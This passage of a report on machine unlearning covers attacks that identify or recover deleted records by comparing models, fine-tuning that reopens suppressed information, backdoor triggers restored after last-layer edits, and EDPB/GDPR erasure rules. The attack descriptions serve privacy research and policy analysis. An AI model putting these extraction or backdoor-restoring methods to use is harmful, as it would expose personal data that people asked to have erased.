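Comparing the models from before and after a deletion can also reveal who asked for it. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, tested image classifiers for which deletion gives exactly the same model as retraining. An attacker with only the new model did no better than chance at identifying the deleted records. An attacker with both the old and new models ranked a deleted record above one still in use 89 to 98 per cent of the time, even when the developer had deleted 250 records at once. The tested models overfit, which makes this attack easier. Showing only the predicted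 labels prevented the attack on one set of images but not on another.

A company that keeps its weights can withdraw the old model, though not the probabilities its users have saved.

### Why output scores cannot prove forgetting

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove that no score based on a model's outputs can show that data has been removed from inside it. For any unlearned model, they construct a second one that gives the same outputs for every input. Its hidden layer also contains everything in the original model's hidden layer, connected to the output by weights of zero. Accuracy, membership tests and comparisons with a retrained model's outputs give both models the same scores, but a probe can read the old data from the second.

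This doesn't matter to someone with only chat access, because no question can get information through a weight of zero. It matters as soon as someone can train the model. For a hidden value f and an output token v, the gradient of the loss with respect to the connecting weight is

(p_v − t_v) × f

where t_v is 1 if v is the correct token and 0 otherwise. Unless f is zero, a single training step gives the weight a value other than zero and reopens the connection.

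The researchers found something similar in trained image classifiers. They used 14 methods to make networks forget the handwritten digit 3, and nearly all reduced accuracy on it to 0.6 per cent or less. One method deleted the output for "3" and left every hidden layer unchanged. The researchers also edited the last layer of networks that contained a backdoor, and the hidden trigger then worked much less often. One training step on 128 images, eight of them with the trigger, raised the trigger's success rate to between 76 and 100 per cent. The same step left a network that had never had the backdoor at 1 to 2 per cent, so the step had not taught the trigger from scratch.

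They recommend training several models without the forgotten data and measuring how much a probe can recover from each layer. An unlearned model's scores should fall within the range of the retrained models' scores. A higher score suggests that data is still hidden in the model. A lower one means the method has removed more than retraining would, which an attacker may also notice. No approximate method they tested stayed within the range on every probe. They did not test language models, but the proof doesn't depend on the kind of data.

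### Fine-tuning services

A customer who can train a model may be able to undo output-level forgetting without receiving the weights. Shankar and colleagues match each threat to a minimum level of forgetting. They consider output suppression enough for copyrighted text that people extract by asking questions. They recommend weakening memorised personal data in the hidden states, even when attackers can fine-tune the model. That is too little protection, because such attackers could still recover Alice's digit from the toy model with its gate set to 0.

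Output-level forgetting can still be a reasonable choice if the provider controls how the model is fine-tuned and deployed. The provider can reject suspicious uploads, test each customer's model before releasing it, filter its answers and correct a mistake for all users at once. It can also apply unlearning after the customer's training rather than before.

Screening may miss attacks like the one by Yoon and colleagues, which used ordinary questions about other people. A filter that blocks one person's address needs some record of the address, so the provider has to keep part of what the person asked it to delete.

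To support its claim, the provider should let testers run the held-out-facts test through the service itself, with all its safeguards switched on.

Roger, who designed the held-out-facts test with Deeb, argues for a stricter standard in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*. If forgetting only means that known attacks fail, one new way of prompting the model can recover data that the developer had declared removed. He thinks current methods are much closer to training a model to refuse than to removing information.

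A reader objected that the held-out-facts test might be too strict. If a developer removed everything about Harry Potter from a model, the gap might be so distinctive that a little training would let the model fill it in. Another commenter replied that an attacker could exploit the gap too. This reply is convincing for private data, because if the gap is enough to work out someone's phone number, the model still contains the number in another form.

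With output-level forgetting, a provider can promise only that its service won't reveal the information, and only while it keeps the weights secret and the safeguards running. If the information has been removed from the model itself, the promise would still hold if someone stole the model.

### Open weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, unlearning is enough only if it removes the information from them. Tests for removal have to vary the attack as well as repeat it. The discussion of Roger's article mentions two methods that were meant to resist fine-tuning. One failed when attackers changed the learning rate, and the other failed when they trained an adapter instead of the full model.

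Even a long series of failed attacks doesn't prove removal. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that proof has to come from how the developer computed the model. Their own classifiers start from fixed image features φ and calculate the remaining weights directly:

W = (G + λI)⁻¹B, with G = Σ φφᵀ and B = Σ φyᵀ

Here y is an image's label, λ is a constant and I is the identity matrix. Each image contributes one term to each sum, so the developer can delete an image by subtracting its terms and solving again. In 2,400 deletion requests, this always gave the same model as retraining, apart from rounding errors. But with features designed entirely by hand, the classifier was right only 49 per cent of the time on a standard ten-class test.

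No useful language model works this way. The nearest equivalents are retraining, filtering the data before training, and using removable modules. In each case, the evidence is a record of the developer's training data, which an auditor would need to be able to check.

Even then, the developer can only promise that the next release won't contain an address. Anyone who kept the old release can still attack it or compare it with the new one.

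### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to erasure. They can use it, for example, when a company has processed their data unlawfully (Velli, 2024). The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, describes it as one of the GDPR rights people exercise most often.

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) explains when a trained model still counts as containing personal data. Training can leave the data "absorbed" in the model's parameters, even if no readable record exists. An authority may treat the model as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract a person's data directly from the model or obtain it by querying the model. The authority must consider every means someone is reasonably likely to use, including after an unintended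 disclosure of the model.

Much of the opinion fits the technical evidence. It allows different levels of testing for a public model and for one that only employees can use. It also notes that controls on a model's outputs may do nothing to prevent direct extraction, and that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks in that test. A developer would struggle to meet this standard for an open model if 50 records were enough to recover half of the forgotten addresses.

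However, the anonymity test covers everyone whose data the developer used. A model could fail it because of other people's data even if it retained none of Alice's, so the test doesn't directly establish whether the developer has fulfilled her request.

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which were open for comment until 30 October 2026, state that with current technology "personal data cannot be easily deleted from a model" after training. They recommend filtering out data with a recognisable format, such as phone numbers, during or after collection.

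The draft also covers sensitive data that a company collects unintentionally. IAPP's *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR* lists stronger output filters among the safeguards the EDPB expects, and Revera's *EDPB Opens Public Consultation on Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI* also mentions unlearning. The EDPB bases this part on a court ruling about search engines. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) objects that the comparison between search engines and AI models is weak, because a company can't remove one person's data from a trained model and can only filter its outputs.

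Regulators can treat unlearning as a safeguard without accepting it as erasure. The EDPB has not approved approximate unlearning in general as a way to comply with an erasure request. Under its 2024 opinion, national authorities assess claims of anonymity model by model. If an authority accepted such a claim after unlearning, its decision would apply only to that model, not to every model unlearned with GA or RMU.

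The EDPB also issued guidelines on anonymisation in July 2026. According to the Icelandic Data Protection Authority's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping* (2026), the test is whether someone can single out a record, link it to other data or infer information about a person. A model trained with heavy gradient ascent could fail this test because it assigns abnormally low probabilities to the records the developer tried to remove, which singles them out.

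### Evidence from deployed models

Most of the attack experiments used open models with up to about 14 billion parameters. The data was either public, like the Enron emails, or invented. Researchers had often added it to the models by fine-tuning, which can change how well it survives unlearning. Gupta and colleagues caution that real deletion requests may involve information that is more complex and appears in more places.

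The Janus attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo targeted a deployed model that had not undergone unlearning. The larger model in a commercial product may have memorised more, but the provider's filters and account checks could make an attack harder.

A provider could test this without exposing anyone's data. It could add random phone numbers for invented people to the pretraining data, unlearn some of the numbers as if those people had asked, and let outside researchers attack the finished service. The researchers would already know the success rate for guessing, so they wouldn't need a retrained model for comparison.
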